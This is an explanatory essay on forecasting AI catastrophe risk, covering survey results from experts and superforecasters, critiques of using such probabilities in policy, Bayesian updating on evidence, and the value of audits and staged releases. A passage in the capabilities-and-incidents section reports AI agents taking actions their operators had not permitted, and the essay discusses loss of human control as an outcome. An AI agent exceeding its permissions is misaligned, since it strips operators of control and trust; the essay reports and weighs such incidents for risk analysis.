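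On other subjects the specialists had no such advantage. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so three years of results, though informative about AI progress, gave almost no help in deciding whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

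### What forecasters believed in 2026

The newest results come from the institute's regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

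| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The odds for 2100 are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and by the end of 2030 everyone will know roughly which scenario came true. These experts therefore expect fairly strong evidence soon, which the participants in 2023 mostly did not. The rapid figure is close to the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, and the slow one matches the superforecasters' 2%. The panels had different members, so this is not evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

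The figures still depend heavily on who answers and how the question is put. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities, the median estimate of extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future before 2100 was 25%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such harm would exceed 70%. They overlap a great deal, so they should not be combined this way, but even the panel's individual figures are hard to reconcile with the February survey's.

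An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, reports a case in which changing only the answer format moved the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about 750,000. It also objects that an earlier survey made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option to reject all three. That second objection matters less for the table above, which gives what experts expect *if* a scenario comes true.

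### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, but nothing resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the many small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, but no such theory covers technological progress and how governments manage it. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend only with a good track record.

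Narayanan and Kapoor did not think track records could help either. They imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each forecasts a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

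Much of that difficulty comes from giving the two forecasters different events, which adds luck to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, with only about a thousand in that range. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone says 1% for a kind of event that happens one time in a million, 300 cases without an occurrence will favour an accurate rival by a factor of 20. A track record can therefore expose exaggerated small probabilities when there are a few hundred comparable events to check. There are none for human extinction, so the argument again depends on the missing reference class.

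Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the estimates were too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They thought forecasts mostly reflected people's priors, since little evidence bears on the question. The institute's own studies support this view. They also thought forecasting experts deserved more trust than AI experts, but the results published in 2025 give little reason to think so.

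They object to using the numbers in public policy, not to forecasting itself. They argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a controversial guess doesn't count as a reason. They advised governments not to restrict AI development, to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to get faster at responding to new evidence. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, developed this position. It argued for making society more resilient and warned that confining powerful AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

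Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI would increase the risk. One reader replied that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should work across a range of estimates, but wanted that range to include high ones. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defended numerical risk estimates, arguing that they make forecasters accountable and complement scenario planning.

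A better reply is that such probabilities matter only where they affect a particular choice, as a researcher pointed out in a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. If a minor precaution is worth taking above 0.1%, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% lead to the same decision. Several of the sceptics said something similar, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If a halt to AI development is justified only above 5%, the two groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions, and no evidence expected by 2030 would reconcile most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for measures like a halt, which demand large sacrifices. But their opponents are right that a government which rejects a halt is still acting as if the risk were below some threshold.

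Another reader raised a problem for both sides. A forecast of AI catastrophe already includes whatever people will do to prevent it, so a low number may depend on the same precautions that someone uses it to argue against. Analysts can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, but they have no such baseline for AI, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product. The institute's conditional forecasts only partly deal with this, since they specify the speed of progress but not how people respond to it.

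### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide while this dispute continues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says they face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The law firm Wiggin adds in its summary that acting on limited evidence could inhibit innovation. Recommending particular policies was outside the report's scope.

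Whether waiting is safe depends on how fast the evidence comes and how much of it a person demands before acting. Suppose the danger is real and each year brings evidence of it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would reach 1% after just over five years and 20% after about 13. If the point of no return were ten years away, a sceptic who would support strong measures at 1% would do so in time, but one who waited for 20% would be about three years late.

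The case for waiting is that early measures can be wrong in ways that are hard to undo, and that a rule written for today's systems may not suit later ones. It also relies on the hope that smaller accidents will come first. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected "warning events" to trigger protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035.

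The absence of a warning would also give little reassurance. By the experts' medians, the chance of no such event by 2035 is roughly 69%, so reaching that year without one would be close to what they already expect and would do little to lower their estimates.

### Capabilities and incidents as evidence

The evidence so far is mostly about what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which almost reached those forecasts with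 more than seven months of the year left.

Concerned people and sceptics may disagree about how much more probable such a result is if catastrophe is likely. For an expert who accepts the 2026 medians and thinks progress up to 2030 will be either slow or rapid, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% raises the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 3.6% to 5.2%. Concerned people would count the result as bad news because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. A sceptic who already expected very capable AI this century can reply that the result has little to do with the real disagreement, which is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

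Evidence of dangerous abilities bears more directly on that. The sceptics in the 2023 study were mostly unpersuaded by theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations would change their views. Years of progress without any sign of such abilities would reassure the concerned group. Both groups therefore thought that dangerous abilities were more likely to be found in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and they disagreed mostly about how likely such a finding was.

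In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things the people running them had not permitted. These incidents are examples of behaviour rather than ability, and they were real events, unlike the thought experiments that had failed to persuade the sceptics.

How strongly such an incident counts as evidence depends on how probable it would have been in a world where AI is not heading for catastrophe. Developers run many agents under imperfect controls, so a sceptic might put this probability at about 60%, against 90% in a dangerous world. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 0.18% and the concerned group's from 20% to 27%. Someone who had thought that AI systems do not behave like this might have said 5% for the safer world. The ratio is then 18, which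 would raise 0.12% to 2.1%. Anyone who did not write down a figure beforehand can now choose 60%, which is a good argument for making forecasts even when they are unreliable.

People worried about AI catastrophe can read the incidents as early steps in the sequence they had predicted. Sceptics can answer that people noticed, reported and studied the incidents, which is how warnings are supposed to work. Both readings rely on incidents that somebody detected, and nobody can tell from the reports how many went unnoticed. Counting incidents, or the agents involved in one, also overstates the evidence, because agents that run on the same model under the same controls tend to fail together.

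Nuclear regulators can use their fault trees to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so two people can look at the same incident and assign very different probabilities to the remaining steps to catastrophe.

### Paying for better evidence

Developers and governments can also delay, test or limit a system to learn more before committing. These steps have option value on the same condition as the surveys in the valley. A pause in training helps if researchers can use the time to examine existing systems or build better controls, but it cannot reveal what a more capable system would do.

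A staged release resembles the small trial. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model, and some forecasters on the 2026 panel took this as a sign that AI had already reached a dangerous threshold. Limited access can show how people misuse a system and which safeguards they get around. It reveals less about harms that appear only when many copies work together or when people come to depend on the system.

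On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which the company had already released. Shortly before, the median expert and the median superforecaster had each given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected a restriction to come later argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

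An outside audit can supply evidence before release, but its value depends on the prior. Suppose releasing a system is worth 1 if it is safe and −500 if it leads to catastrophe, so release makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.2%. A safe system passes the audit 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. The table applies the two groups' medians to this one system as prior probabilities of catastrophe.

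| Prior | Best choice without the audit | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Release | 0.04%: release | 0.8%: do not release |
| 20% | Do not release | 7.7%: do not release | 64%: do not release |

The sceptic has strong reason to want this audit, because it raises the project's expected value from 0.40 to 0.72, a gain of almost a third of the value of a safe release. The audit is worth nothing to the concerned person, because no result would change their choice. To change that choice, a pass would need a likelihood ratio of at least 125, so at most about 1 in 140 dangerous systems could pass. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require auditing about 400 systems known to be dangerous and having all of them fail.
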